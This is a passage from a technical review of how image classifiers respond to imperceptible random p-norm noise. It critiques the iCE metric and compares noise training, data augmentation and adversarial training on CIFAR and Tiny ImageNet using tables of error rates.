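| L-infinity | 0.32 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The six CIFAR epsilons span more than six orders of magnitude, but the L2 lengths differ only by a factor of two. The lengths average about 0.50, the conventional L2 limit in research on attacks against CIFAR classifiers. The epsilons in the earlier version give a similar range, from about 0.3 to 0.65, if its code followed the printed procedure. The researchers later cut some of the epsilons by half or more, but the noise they chose by eye still had about the same L2 length.

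The corruptions differ more in how they distribute the change over the picture. L0.5 noise concentrates it in a few values. In a CIFAR picture, the most affected value typically moves by about 20 grey levels, while about half of the values change by less than half a level, so saving the picture as an ordinary image file would erase those smaller changes. L-infinity noise never moves a value by more than 2.55 levels. A viewer might notice one kind of noise and miss the other, although their L2 lengths are similar.

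Five of the six corruptions are stronger for Tiny ImageNet than for CIFAR, even per pixel value, and the sixth, L-infinity noise, is equally strong. L2 noise, for example, typically changes each value by 4.6 grey levels for Tiny ImageNet and 2.3 for CIFAR. Weaker noise therefore cannot explain why Tiny ImageNet networks have much lower iCE values.

### How far the corruptions overlap

If the balls for different distances cover much the same region, then testing with several of them is partly redundant. Siedel and colleagues expected the balls to cover very different regions, because their volumes differ enormously at equal epsilon. In 20 dimensions, the L-infinity ball has about 40 million times the volume of the L2 ball, which in turn has about 60 billion times the volume of the L1 ball. (The paper's appendix lists these ratios the wrong way round for five dimensions and above.)

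They then compared an L2 ball with an epsilon of 4 to other balls in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR picture. They drew 1,000 samples from the L2 ball and counted how many also lay inside a second ball, such as an L1 ball. They also counted how many samples from the second ball lay inside the L2 ball, and repeated both counts for a range of sizes of the second ball. With L1, one ball mostly contained the other at nearly every size. With L0.5 and L-infinity, neither ball contained many samples from the other over a wide range of sizes. L0 noise almost never overlapped with the L2 ball.

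A theorem by Schechtman and Schmuckenschläger, described in *The maximum entropy principle and volumetric properties of Orlicz balls* (2020), predicts such abrupt results. It concerns the overlap of two p-norm balls of adjusted size, which is the probability that a random point in one ball is small enough in the other ball's norm to lie in that ball too. As the dimension grows, this probability tends to 1 on one side of a threshold and to 0 on the other. According to *Spectral flatness and the volume of intersections of p-ellipsoids* (2021), the limit at the threshold is one half.

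The formula for the L2 length shows roughly where the thresholds lie in Siedel's comparison. These figures are again this reference's own:

| Second ball | Its samples lie inside the L2 ball when its epsilon is | The L2 samples lie inside it when its epsilon is |
|---|---|---|
| L0.5 | below 249,000 | above 460,000 |
| L1 | below 157 | above 177 |
| L-infinity | below 0.125 | above about 0.27 |

For L1, the balls are largely separate only at radii between 157 and 177. For L0.5 and L-infinity, the range in which they are largely separate spans nearly a factor of two or more, as in the experiment.

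Siedel and colleagues conclude that training or testing on many kinds of random noise with p above zero makes little difference, because most of the samples come from the same region. The overlap alone does not establish this, since one ball can contain another without the two producing similar samples. For example, the L-infinity noise in iCE has an L2 length of 0.32, so it lies inside the L2 ball with an epsilon of 0.5. But nearly all samples from that L2 ball lie at its surface, and the chance that one falls within 0.32 of the centre is less than 1 in $10^{500}$.

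The central limit theorem gives a better argument for the same conclusion. If a classifier has nearly flat boundaries and its sensitivity is spread over many values, the effect of the noise depends almost entirely on the noise's L2 length, so the six corruptions are effectively one test at six strengths. The differences in strength still matter. With a flat boundary, if L2 noise changes the answer for an image 10% of the time, L1 noise would change it about 16% of the time and L-infinity noise about 2%.

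The earlier version of the paper makes a similar point about a broader test with more visible noise, where averaging over distances is much like averaging over epsilons. But it defends the mixture in iCE by arguing that the limit of visibility probably differs between distances. This is reasonable, since people may well react differently to a few large changes than to many tiny ones. It justifies using several distances to find out which noise is invisible. Once that is known, one or two kinds of noise at their largest invisible strength might test a near-linear classifier almost as well as six.

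### The effect of dividing by the clean error

Siedel and colleagues divide by the clean error to emphasise the relative loss, since they consider any loss from invisible noise particularly undesirable. A relative measure has some appeal because a user faces twice as many mistakes when a classifier's error rises from 1% to 2%, but would hardly notice a rise from 40% to 41%.

But the division can also reverse a ranking. Two of the DenseNets trained on CIFAR-10 show this:

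| Training | Clean error | iCE | Average error under noise | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.37% | 17.2% | 6.29% | 0.92 |
| RandAugment | 4.59% | 19.0% | 5.46% | 0.87 |

The network trained with RandAugment makes fewer mistakes than the other network, both with and without noise, and loses slightly less accuracy when noise is added. Its iCE is still higher because its clean error is lower, so choosing the network with the better iCE would mean choosing the less accurate one.

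The division matters even more in comparisons between datasets. A rise in error of 0.92 points gives an iCE of 17.2% for the standard CIFAR-10 network, but it would give 4.0% for the standard CIFAR-100 network and 2.5% for the one trained on Tiny ImageNet. The actual iCE on Tiny ImageNet is 1.4%, about a twelfth of the CIFAR-10 figure, although the error rises by 0.52 points, more than half the rise on CIFAR-10. The iCE on CIFAR-100 is 12.4%, also lower than on CIFAR-10, but the error rises by 2.88 points, about three times as much.

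Noise training usually raises the clean error, which lowers iCE even if faint noise adds as many errors as before. This effect is small in Siedel's results. One CIFAR-100 network trained with L1 noise has a clean error of 29.12%, compared with 23.21% after standard training. If faint noise still raised its error by 2.88 points, its iCE would be 9.9%. Its actual iCE is −0.1%, so most of the improvement comes from the noise adding fewer errors.

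Reporting the clean error and the rise in percentage points alongside iCE would avoid these problems without extra computation, since calculating iCE already requires both.

### Changes that cancel out

The iCE counts the net change in mistakes. Let $a$ be the share of test images that go from right to wrong under a corruption, and $b$ the share that go from wrong to right. Then

$$E_i - E_{\text{clean}} = a - b$$

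A rise of 92 mistakes in 10,000 images could mean that 92 right answers became wrong and no wrong answer became right, or that 200 became wrong and 108 became right. The iCE is the same in both cases, although 92 images change between right and wrong in the first and 308 in the second. The iCE also does not count images that go from one wrong class to another.

Noise can push images across a decision boundary in both directions, so some of the changes probably cancel out. If equally many images lay at each small distance on the right and wrong sides, about as many answers would become right as became wrong, and the iCE would be close to zero however many answers changed. The iCE therefore depends on the imbalance between the two sides as well as on how many images lie near the boundary.

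Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose. The net figure is the right one for measuring a classifier's accuracy under faint noise. But Siedel and colleagues argue that a classifier should generalise in line with human perception. A correction is also a failure by that standard, because the person saw no reason for the answer to change. A classifier with an iCE of zero can therefore still fail by giving different answers for pictures that look identical.

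### How precise the figure is

A test set is a sample, so iCE varies by chance. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, and both error rates come from the same images, so only those that change between right and wrong contribute to the uncertainty of the rise. For one corruption and $N$ test images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a + b - (a - b)^2}{N}}$$

The standard errors below are this reference's own estimates for the standard CIFAR-10 network, which made 92 more mistakes with the noise. If no wrong answers became right, the standard error of the increase is about 0.10 percentage points, or 1.8 points of iCE after dividing by 5.37%. If 200 answers became wrong and 108 became right, it is about 0.18 percentage points, or 3.3 points of iCE.

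Averaging over six corruptions reduces the uncertainty by a factor of $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.4, if the corruptions change answers independently, and not at all if they change the answers for exactly the same images. The standard error of the iCE is therefore between 0.7 and 1.8 points in the case without corrections, and between 1.3 and 3.3 points in the case with 108 corrections. Chance variation in the clean error adds a little more.

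An iCE of 17.2% is therefore well above zero, but the difference between 17.2% and 19.0% could easily be chance. The RandAugment network's rise is smaller by about five images out of 10,000, which is also too few to show that it loses less accuracy. Drawing fresh noise for the same images many times would remove the uncertainty from the noise, but only more test images would reduce the rest.

Training also adds variation, because networks trained the same way from different random starting points have slightly different boundaries. For the earlier version of the paper, Siedel and colleagues trained five networks per setting on CIFAR-10 and reported 95% confidence intervals. The published version covers more datasets and network designs but gives single figures without intervals, and recommends repeated runs for future work.

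## Experiments on classifiers trained with strong augmentation

In the experiments by Siedel and colleagues, strong augmentation usually weakened the effect of faint noise, but none of the four methods removed it on the CIFAR datasets. Training with noise did remove the effect, but it also added mistakes on clean pictures, often more than it prevented.

Siedel and colleagues tested DenseNet, WideResNet and ResNeXt, three designs of convolutional network, a type that scans a picture with small learned filters. They trained each design on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet for 150 passes through the training pictures. Some networks had only standard training. Others also had an augmentation method (RandAugment, TrivialAugment, AugMix or Mixup), noise training, or an augmentation method followed by noise.

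### The training noise

When Siedel and colleagues trained with a single kind of noise, they used six distances (L0, L0.5, L1, L2, L50 and L-infinity) at two strengths each. At an epsilon of 0.01, L0 noise sets about 31 of the values in a CIFAR picture to 0 or 1, which moves each by half the full scale on average. The other five kinds spread smaller changes over the picture. The formula in the previous section gives them L2 lengths between about 0.6 and 2.6 for CIFAR, compared with 0.3 to 0.6 for the noise in iCE.

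There are also three mixtures of settings, C1, C2 and C3. During training, one setting is picked at random from the mixture, and each group of eight images shares a noise sample to save computing time.

| Mixture | Distances | Strengths for each | Settings in total | Strongest L2 noise for CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | L0, L0.5, L1, L2, L5, L10, L50, L200, L-infinity | 10 | 90 | 5 |
| C2 | L0, L2, L-infinity | 10 | 30 | 5 |
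| C3 | the same nine as C1 | the weakest 5 of the 10 | 45 | 1.5 |

The noise ranges in C1 and C3 extend down to the strengths used in iCE, or below them. Networks trained on these mixtures have therefore seen noise much like the test noise, so we should expect a low iCE. C1 also uses the same 90 settings as another of the study's tests, the average p-norm error, which covers faint to very strong noise.

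### How much augmentation helps

The table gives the iCE of the DenseNets trained without noise. The figures in brackets are the corresponding percentage-point increases in error, calculated here from iCE and clean error.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.2% (0.92) | 12.4% (2.88) | 1.4% (0.52) |
| RandAugment | 19.0% (0.87) | 9.6% (2.09) | 1.4% (0.50) |
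| Mixup | 14.7% (0.68) | 7.7% (1.71) | 0.6% (0.21) |
| TrivialAugment | 8.4% (0.37) | 9.0% (1.80) | 0.7% (0.24) |
| AugMix | 4.6% (0.22) | 3.6% (0.84) | 1.9% (0.70) |

Siedel and colleagues conclude that models trained with state-of-the-art augmentation are "still equally vulnerable" to imperceptible random noise. This fairly describes RandAugment on CIFAR-10 and roughly describes Mixup there. It is wrong for AugMix, which cuts iCE by more than two thirds on both CIFAR datasets, and for TrivialAugment, which halves iCE on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, all four methods score better than standard training.

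The gap between 17.2% and 4.6% is too large to be plausibly explained by the random choice of test images, since the standard error for the standard CIFAR-10 network is at most about three points. The gap between RandAugment and TrivialAugment on CIFAR-100 could easily be due to that choice.

The iCE also depends on the design of the network. With AugMix on CIFAR-10, the ResNeXt has an iCE of 9.2%, twice that of the DenseNet. With RandAugment, the WideResNet has 12.1% and the DenseNet 19.0%. TrivialAugment gives between 7.0% and 10.5% on CIFAR-10 across the three designs. The paper prints standard-training results only for the DenseNet and puts the rest in an online repository, so its tables don't show how much augmentation helped the other two designs.

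Siedel and colleagues did not investigate why AugMix does best on CIFAR. One possible reason is that AugMix blends several distorted copies of a picture with the original. This shifts most of the pixel values a little, as faint noise does, whereas RandAugment mostly makes large changes that a person would notice immediately.

The result for standard training on CIFAR-100 also shows that enough images lie close to the decision boundary for faint noise to matter, which the theory had left open. If the boundary is flat, noise pushes at most half of an image's noisy copies across it, so a rise of 2.88 points means that at least about 6 in every 100 test images lie close enough for the noise to change the classifier's answer.

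The Tiny ImageNet result is harder to interpret. The L2 noise moves a picture by about 0.018 along any one direction, twice as far as on CIFAR, but the error rises less. The pictures may lie further from the decision boundary, or newly correct answers may offset more of the newly wrong ones, since the network gets 37% of its test pictures wrong and noise can correct some of those by chance. Siedel and colleagues do not report how many answers changed in each direction, so the low iCE doesn't show that answers on Tiny ImageNet are stable.

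### What noise training costs

The fullest results for noise training are for the DenseNet on CIFAR-100. In the next table, the first two columns of figures come from the paper. The third is the average error under the six faint noises, calculated here as

$$E_{\text{clean}} \times (1 + \mathrm{iCE})$$

The last two columns split the visible corruptions in mCE into four types of noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle) and 15 others, which include blur, weather and compression. The paper gives the error for the 15, and the error for the four was calculated by subtraction. All columns except iCE show the percentage of pictures the network gets wrong.

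| Training noise (epsilon) | Clean | iCE | Faint noise | Visible noise | Other visible corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 12.4% | 26.1 | 70.6 | 46.2 |
| L0 (0.01) | 24.1 | 8.6% | 26.2 | 53.2 | 45.8 |
| L0 (0.03) | 23.6 | 7.7% | 25.4 | 56.4 | 44.8 |
| L0.5 (75,000) | 25.9 | −1.0% | 25.6 | 55.7 | 45.8 |
| L0.5 (150,000) | 26.4 | −0.1% | 26.3 | 39.2 | 44.2 |
| L1 (50) | 25.7 | −1.0% | 25.4 | 57.8 | 45.1 |
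| L1 (100) | 29.1 | −0.1% | 29.1 | 43.2 | 46.3 |
| L2 (1) | 24.8 | 0.0% | 24.8 | 61.0 | 45.7 |
| L2 (2.5) | 29.0 | −0.4% | 28.9 | 46.1 | 46.4 |
| L50 (0.03) | 24.8 | −0.7% | 24.6 | 61.4 | 45.3 |
| L50 (0.08) | 29.0 | −0.5% | 28.8 | 48.3 | 46.7 |
| L-infinity (0.02) | 25.1 | −0.6% | 24.9 | 60.5 | 45.5 |
| L-infinity (0.04) | 28.9 | −0.2% | 28.8 | 50.1 | 47.0 |
| C1 | 27.5 | 0.8% | 27.7 | 31.4 | 41.9 |
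| C2 | 26.0 | 0.9% | 26.3 | 30.2 | 41.8 |
| C3 | 24.6 | 0.7% | 24.8 | 34.9 | 41.7 |

Training with any kind of noise except L0 brings iCE to within one point of zero. The choice among these other kinds makes little difference, as the theory predicts for noise that spreads over many values. Training with L0 noise leaves most of the problem. Perhaps it teaches a network to ignore isolated extreme values, which doesn't help when every value shifts slightly.

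On CIFAR-100, the 13 networks whose iCE is close to zero have a clean error 1.4 to 5.9 percentage points higher than the standard network's. Seven of the 13 also get more pictures wrong under faint noise than the standard network, although its iCE is 12.4% and theirs is about zero. For two of the seven (L0.5 at the higher strength, and C2), the difference is only about 0.2 points and could be chance. The other five are worse by 1.6 to 3.0 points. Their answers are stable under faint noise partly because they already make the extra mistakes on clean pictures.

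Weaker training noise gives a better tradeoff between error on noisy images and error on clean ones. With C3, the error under faint noise falls from 26.1% to 24.8%, while the clean error rises from 23.2% to 24.6%. C3 therefore makes fewer total mistakes than standard training only if faint noise affects more than about half of the images.

How much training with noise raises the clean error depends on more than the noise's L2 length. L-infinity noise with an epsilon of 0.04 has a length of about 1.3, half that of L2 noise with an epsilon of 2.5, yet both raise the clean error by nearly six points. L0.5 noise of about the same length as the L2 noise raises it by only three. Siedel and colleagues also found that training on L0.5 or L1 noise protected networks against L-infinity noise better than training on L-infinity noise did. L0.5 noise leaves many values almost untouched, so perhaps a network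 trained on it can still use fine detail that it would learn to ignore if trained on L-infinity noise.

Averaged over the three designs and both CIFAR datasets, the mixtures raise the clean error by 2.5 points for C1, 1.8 for C2 and 1.1 for C3. On Tiny ImageNet the increases are smaller, and for C3 the clean error falls by 0.14 points.

### Adding noise to strong augmentation

A developer who wants an accurate classifier would probably start with one of the augmentation methods and then consider whether to add noise. This table gives the DenseNet's percentage errors on CIFAR-100, first on clean pictures and then under faint noise. The noise figures are again this reference's own calculations.

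| Augmentation | Without noise training | With C1 | With C2 | With C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 22.2 / 23.9 | 23.9 / 24.0 | 23.4 / 23.5 | 22.8 / 22.9 |
| AugMix | 23.3 / 24.1 | 25.2 / 25.4 | 25.0 / 25.3 | 24.3 / 24.5 |
| TrivialAugment | 20.0 / 21.8 | 22.7 / 23.0 | 22.4 / 22.7 | 21.9 / 22.0 |

TrivialAugment alone has an iCE of 9.0%, so its error under faint noise is 20.04 × 1.09 = 21.8%. Adding C3 reduces iCE to 0.5%, but the error under faint noise is 21.92 × 1.005 = 22.0%. The second network therefore does no better under faint noise despite its much lower iCE, and it misclassifies about 190 more of the 10,000 clean test pictures. A requirement that iCE be close to zero would reject the network in this table that makes the fewest mistakes under faint noise.

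The classifier trained with Mixup does benefit from noise training. C3 reduces its error under faint noise from 23.9% to 22.9% but raises its error on clean images by 0.7 points. This lowers the overall error when faint noise affects more than about 40% of the images.

CIFAR-10 shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Adding C3 lowers the error under faint noise from 5.3% to 5.0% for Mixup, but raises it from 4.8% to 5.0% for TrivialAugment and from 5.1% to 5.3% for AugMix. On Tiny ImageNet, adding C3 to TrivialAugment lowers the error by about half a point on both clean and faintly noisy pictures.

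These comparisons concern only faint noise. Noise training helps far more when the noise is strong. For example, adding C3 to TrivialAugment on CIFAR-100 reduces the average p-norm error from 42.7% to 26.6%. Someone who expects visibly noisy images therefore has a good reason to use noise training, regardless of its effect on iCE.

### Blur, weather and other damage

Training on a single kind of noise does little to protect against other kinds of corruption. Siedel and colleagues report results for four of the single-noise settings, averaged over the three designs. On the CIFAR datasets, these settings reduce the error under the 15 non-noise corruptions by 0.3 to 1.7 points. By subtraction, the error under the four visible noises falls by about 12 to 23 points. On Tiny ImageNet, the same training slightly increases the error under the 15 non-noise corruptions.

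The mixtures do better, with reductions of 3.5 to 5.0 points on CIFAR and 0.5 to 0.8 on Tiny ImageNet. One reason may be that networks can overfit to one strength of noise. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* reports that networks trained with Gaussian noise overfit to the standard deviation used in training and lose accuracy on common corruptions. In Siedel's single-noise training, almost every sample has the full strength, whereas the mixtures contain five or ten strengths for each distance.

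According to the abstract of the published paper, training on a combination of p-norm corruptions improves robustness significantly, even on top of state-of-the-art augmentation. That holds for mCE on average, but mCE includes the four noises. Without them, the DenseNet results on CIFAR depend on the augmentation:

| Augmentation | CIFAR-10, without noise training | CIFAR-10, with C1, C2 or C3 | CIFAR-100, without noise training | CIFAR-100, with C1, C2 or C3 |
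|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 17.7% | 15.3–15.4% | 42.7% | 39.3–39.5% |
| AugMix | 11.7% | 11.3–12.2% | 35.9% | 35.8–36.4% |
| TrivialAugment | 11.1% | 13.1–14.2% | 33.3% | 37.3–37.8% |

With TrivialAugment, noise training makes the networks worse on blur, weather and the other non-noise corruptions, so the whole improvement in mCE comes from the noise corruptions. The results are better on Tiny ImageNet, where C2 reduces the error under the 15 corruptions for all three augmentation methods, though only by 0.1 to 2.0 points.

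### An odd result on Tiny ImageNet

One set of figures in the paper looks wrong. The DenseNet trained on Tiny ImageNet with TrivialAugment has an average p-norm error of 72.4%, compared with 53.8% after standard training. If these figures are correct, TrivialAugment makes the network much worse at handling random noise.

None of the other results support this. TrivialAugment reduces the average p-norm error by about 11 percentage points on both CIFAR datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, it also reduces the error under the benchmark's four visible noises from about 81% to 73%, and its iCE is half that of standard training. RandAugment, which uses similar transformations, has an average p-norm error of 52.5%.

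A likelier explanation appears in the neighbouring column, which gives the error under the 15 corruptions that are not noise:

| Network, trained with TrivialAugment | Average p-norm error | Error under the 15 other corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 72.36% | 72.39% |
| WideResNet | 77.88% | 77.92% |
| ResNeXt | 74.95% | 74.98% |

The two figures differ by only 0.03 or 0.04 points for each of the three designs, but by several points in nearly all the other rows. Two unrelated tests are unlikely to agree so closely three times. A mistake in calculating or copying the p-norm figures is more likely, although the table alone cannot prove it. The preprint and the final version contain the same numbers. The iCE values in these rows look normal, but the p-norm figures are poor evidence that TrivialAugment does harm.

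### Limits of the experiments

The images in the study are at most 64 pixels wide, and the networks are all convolutional, each trained on one small dataset. The results therefore provide little evidence about large models pretrained on millions of photographs.

The figures also lack confidence intervals. In later work from the same group, *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) repeated their tuning experiments five times per setting and found relatively high variance between runs. Small differences in the 2023 results, such as an error of 21.8% against 22.0%, could therefore easily come from a different random starting point. The broad findings are safer because they were consistent across networks. Ten single-noise networks and three mixtures all brought iCE close to zero on CIFAR-100, and stronger noise raised the clean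 error every time.

### Augmentation since then

The 2025 paper shows how far augmentation for visible corruptions has advanced. Siedel and colleagues add artificial pictures to the training set, drawn from a million made by a generative model. They then restyle some of the real and artificial pictures with the colours and textures of paintings. Artificial pictures often have unrealistic textures, which restyling replaces while largely keeping the shapes of the objects. They also apply TrivialAugment.

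The next table gives a WideResNet's accuracy under the benchmark's 15 main corruptions. NoisyMix, previously the leading method on CIFAR, combines AugMix with a form of Mixup that also adds noise inside the network. Most figures are the best of three runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.6% | 48.1% | 24.7% |
| AugMix | 86.6% | 63.0% | 36.1% |
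| TrivialAugment | 87.1% | 65.0% | 39.6% |
| NoisyMix | 92.4% | 72.4% | 40.9% |
| Artificial and restyled pictures with TrivialAugment | 91.4% | 71.1% | 49.3% |

The new method reached 93.5% on CIFAR-10, 74.9% on CIFAR-100 and about 50% on Tiny ImageNet after 600 passes through the training data, with some noise and random erasing added for the CIFAR datasets. Clean accuracy also rose, reaching 83.1% on CIFAR-100 compared with 77.4% after standard training.

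Noise still has mixed effects in this setting. Siedel and colleagues added random noise in patches and also erased random parts of the picture. On CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy under visible corruptions by 2.2 points but lowered clean accuracy by 0.5 points. On Tiny ImageNet, it lowered both.

They don't report iCE or any other test with faint noise. TrivialAugment alone had an iCE between 6.6% and 10.5% on the CIFAR datasets. The new method could well have the same weakness, because training on artificial or restyled pictures doesn't expose a network to random changes in single pixels. NoisyMix might do better because it includes noise.

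Work on full-sized pictures has also focused on visible damage. *Suppress and Diversify* is based on the observation that some of a network's internal filters respond much more steadily to corrupted pictures than others. In a ResNet-18, the share of steady responses fell from layer to layer under both Gaussian noise and fog. The network lost less accuracy on corrupted pictures when the researchers kept only the steadier half of the first layer's filters than when they kept only the other half. Their method selects the steadier filters during training and makes flipped or rearranged copies of them.

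The method lowers the mCE of ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each older augmentation method it was combined with, from 72.8% to 68.1% with AugMix, from 70.3% to 67.7% with TrivialAugment and from 71.7% to 68.1% with Mixup. The clean accuracy of a single network drops by 1.3 to 1.8 points, but averaging the predictions of several networks restores it. The main comparison uses ImageNet-C and three similar sets of visible corruptions, with no separate score for noise that people cannot see.

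*Improving and Evaluating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers* (Siedel, Shao and colleagues, 2026), published in a book of revised conference papers, returns to training and testing with p-norm noise. But the benchmarks used to compare newer augmentation methods do not give a network a higher score for ignoring imperceptible noise, so a method can lead them without anyone having measured its iCE.

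## Other measures of the same weakness and what they found

Several groups have used measures other than iCE to test how random noise changes classifiers' answers. Their results for CIFAR-10 are fairly consistent when put on one scale, although the figures at first look far apart because the groups chose different noise strengths and counted different things as failures. The results also cover adversarial training, a remedy missing from Siedel's 2023 experiments.

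### Noise scaled to the gap between classes

A few researchers set the noise strengths in iCE by eye. A year earlier, Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) had instead calculated the strength from the dataset in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*. Their idea builds on *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020), which examines whether a classifier must give up accuracy to become robust.

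Yang and colleagues measured the L-infinity distance from each picture to the nearest picture with a different label. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between pictures from different classes is 0.212 for two training pictures and 0.220 for a test picture and a training picture. Both distances are about seven times the usual limit for attacks, 0.031.

If the smallest distance between pictures of different classes is $2r$ and noise moves a picture of a cat by less than $r$, the noisy copy is less than $r$ from the original and, by the triangle inequality, more than $2r - r = r$ from every picture of anything else. A classifier that gives each point the class of the nearest picture would therefore classify every clean picture and every noisy copy correctly. Yang and colleagues proved this and concluded that accuracy and robustness are compatible in principle.

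The theorem shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists but gives no way to train one. The classifier in the proof depends on where all the pictures of each class lie, including unseen ones, while a real program has only its training pictures to learn from. The measurements cover only the pictures in the datasets, and Yang and colleagues say that these measurements do not imply perfect accuracy on all possible pictures.

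Siedel and colleagues took half the smallest distance as the strength of their test noise. Their measure, minimal separation corruption robustness (MSCR), is the relative change in accuracy under that noise:

$$\mathrm{MSCR} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{noisy}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}}$$

A classifier with an MSCR of zero is as accurate with the noise as without it, and one with an MSCR of −10% classifies a tenth fewer images correctly when the noise is added. Siedel and colleagues interpret a negative value as an avoidable loss of accuracy, since the theorem shows that some classifier would not have this loss.

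For CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance is 0.106. Noise of that size moves each value by up to 27 grey levels, ten times as far as the L-infinity noise in iCE, and is clearly visible. The distance is so large partly because two pictures are at least 0.212 apart in L-infinity if even one value differs by that much.

The noise strength also depends on a single pair of pictures, so one labelling mistake could make MSCR meaningless for a dataset. SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, contains one picture twice with different labels, which makes the smallest distance between differently labelled pictures zero. Yang and colleagues had to remove three of its 73,257 training pictures to get a distance of 0.094.

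### What twenty training runs found

Siedel and colleagues trained WideResNets on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of uniform L-infinity noise. They repeated each setting 20 times and tested each network on clean images and on one noisy copy of each. The table gives average accuracies in percent.

| Training noise | No test noise | Test noise 0.01 | Test noise 0.02 | MSCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.68 | 91.45 | 90.68 | −35.4% |
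| 0.01 | 91.93 | 91.90 | 91.53 | −34.0% |
| 0.02 | 91.92 | 91.96 | 91.87 | −26.5% |
| 0.03 | 91.31 | 91.35 | 91.46 | −18.8% |
| 0.07 | 88.65 | 88.68 | 88.82 | −0.4% |
| 0.106 | 86.05 | 86.09 | 86.16 | 2.5% |
| 0.15 | 81.99 | 82.00 | 82.08 | 2.7% |

After standard training, noise of 0.01 lowers accuracy by 0.23 percentage points. This drop is smaller than the 95% confidence interval of either average, which is about 0.3 points each way. But each run tested the same network with and without noise, so the drop may be more certain than those intervals suggest. Stronger noise clearly lowers accuracy, by 1.0 points at 0.02 and by 2.5 points, to 89.18%, at 0.03.

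Doubling the noise from 0.01 to 0.02 multiplies the loss by 4.4, and tripling it multiplies the loss by 11. We would expect roughly this if right and wrong answers were about equally common at the decision boundary and right answers became more common further away. The faintest noise would then turn right answers wrong about as often as wrong answers right, while stronger noise would change more and more answers that were right.

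MSCR is a poor substitute for a test with faint noise. Training with noise of 0.01 reduces the accuracy loss under test noise of 0.01 from 0.23 points to 0.03, but it barely changes MSCR. The network with the best MSCR also has the lowest clean accuracy in the table. Siedel and colleagues explain the positive MSCR values by noting that misclassified pictures tend to lie closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, so noise often pushes them to the correct side. Training with strong noise has also moved the boundary away from the pictures the network classifies correctly.

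They also looked for a sudden fall in accuracy near the half-distance of 0.106 and found none. They conclude that noise of other strengths would measure robustness as well.

Training with noise of 0.01 or 0.02 raised clean accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point, but Siedel and colleagues say 20 runs are too few to establish a gain. They had stronger evidence from a dataset with only two values per example, which was simple enough for them to do 1,200 runs. Training with a suitable amount of noise reduced the clean error of a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, from 0.47% to 0.22%.

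### How often each picture survives

Accuracy under noise combines all the pictures in one figure. Probabilistic robustness starts with a single picture $x$ and its true class $y$. It is the probability that the classifier $f$ gives the right answer when a random change $\delta$ of at most $\gamma$ is added:

$$\mathrm{PR}(x, \gamma) = P_{\delta}\left(f(x + \delta) = y\right)$$

Researchers usually report the average over the pictures that the classifier gets right without noise. They may also report ProbAcc, the share of those pictures for which the probability is at least $1 - \rho$, where $\rho$ is the failure rate they will tolerate.

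Suppose two networks each classify ten pictures correctly. Network A also correctly classifies 98% of the noisy copies of each picture. Network B correctly classifies every noisy copy of nine pictures but fails on 20% of the noisy copies of the tenth. Both average 98% accuracy on the noisy copies. If we tolerate a failure rate of 5% per picture, ProbAcc is 100% for A and 90% for B. If we tolerate only 1%, it is 0% for A and still 90% for B.

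*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses both measures to compare 229 networks on seven datasets. For most datasets, its faintest noise is uniform L-infinity noise of up to 8/255, or about 0.03. On a CIFAR picture, this noise has an L2 length of 1.0, twice the average in iCE, and typically changes a value by 4.6 grey levels. Each picture was tested with 100 noisy copies. The table gives results in percent for a ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. KL-PGD is a variant of adversarial training.

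| Training | Clean accuracy | Average survival of right answers | ProbAcc, 10% tolerated | ProbAcc, 1% tolerated | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85 | 97.64 | 95.04 | 89.82 | 0.00 |
| Noise | 94.17 | 99.12 | 97.78 | 94.90 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial | 83.83 | 99.63 | 99.05 | 98.01 | 46.34 |
| KL-PGD | 87.55 | 99.63 | 99.07 | 98.14 | 44.77 |

After standard training, an average of 97.64% of correct answers stay correct when noise is added. But about 5% of the pictures fail in more than a tenth of their noisy copies. These pictures account for at least 47% of all failures, because the others fail too rarely to account for more than 53%. This fits the geometric account, in which noise mainly affects the pictures closest to the decision boundary.

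The strictest ProbAcc is only approximate with 100 copies per picture. A picture passes if at most one copy fails, so one with a true failure rate of 2% would pass about 40% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues found that the code for an earlier training method had included pictures the network got wrong even without noise when calculating ProbAcc. They left such pictures out, arguing that staying wrong under noise is not a meaningful kind of robustness. Their figures therefore show how many right answers become wrong under noise, but not how many wrong answers become right.

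### Adversarial training as a remedy

In standard adversarial training, a program searches in ten small steps for a change to each training picture that makes the network do worse. The network then learns from the altered picture. In PRBench, the search increased the time for each pass through the training data from 3 seconds to 30.

After adversarial training, faint noise causes a classifier to mislabel 0.37% of the images it had labeled correctly, compared with 0.88% after noise training and 2.36% after standard training. This is plausible because moving the decision boundary away from an image in the worst-case direction usually moves it away in other directions too.

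But the network starts with far fewer right answers. Multiplying clean accuracy by average survival gives the percentage of test pictures that a network gets right both without noise and with it:

| Noise up to | Standard training | Noise training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 94.2 | 83.8 |
| 0.03 | 92.6 | 93.3 | 83.5 |
| 0.08 | 72.3 | 85.6 | 82.1 |
| 0.10 | 58.5 | 77.5 | 81.0 |
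| 0.12 | 44.6 | 66.4 | 79.5 |

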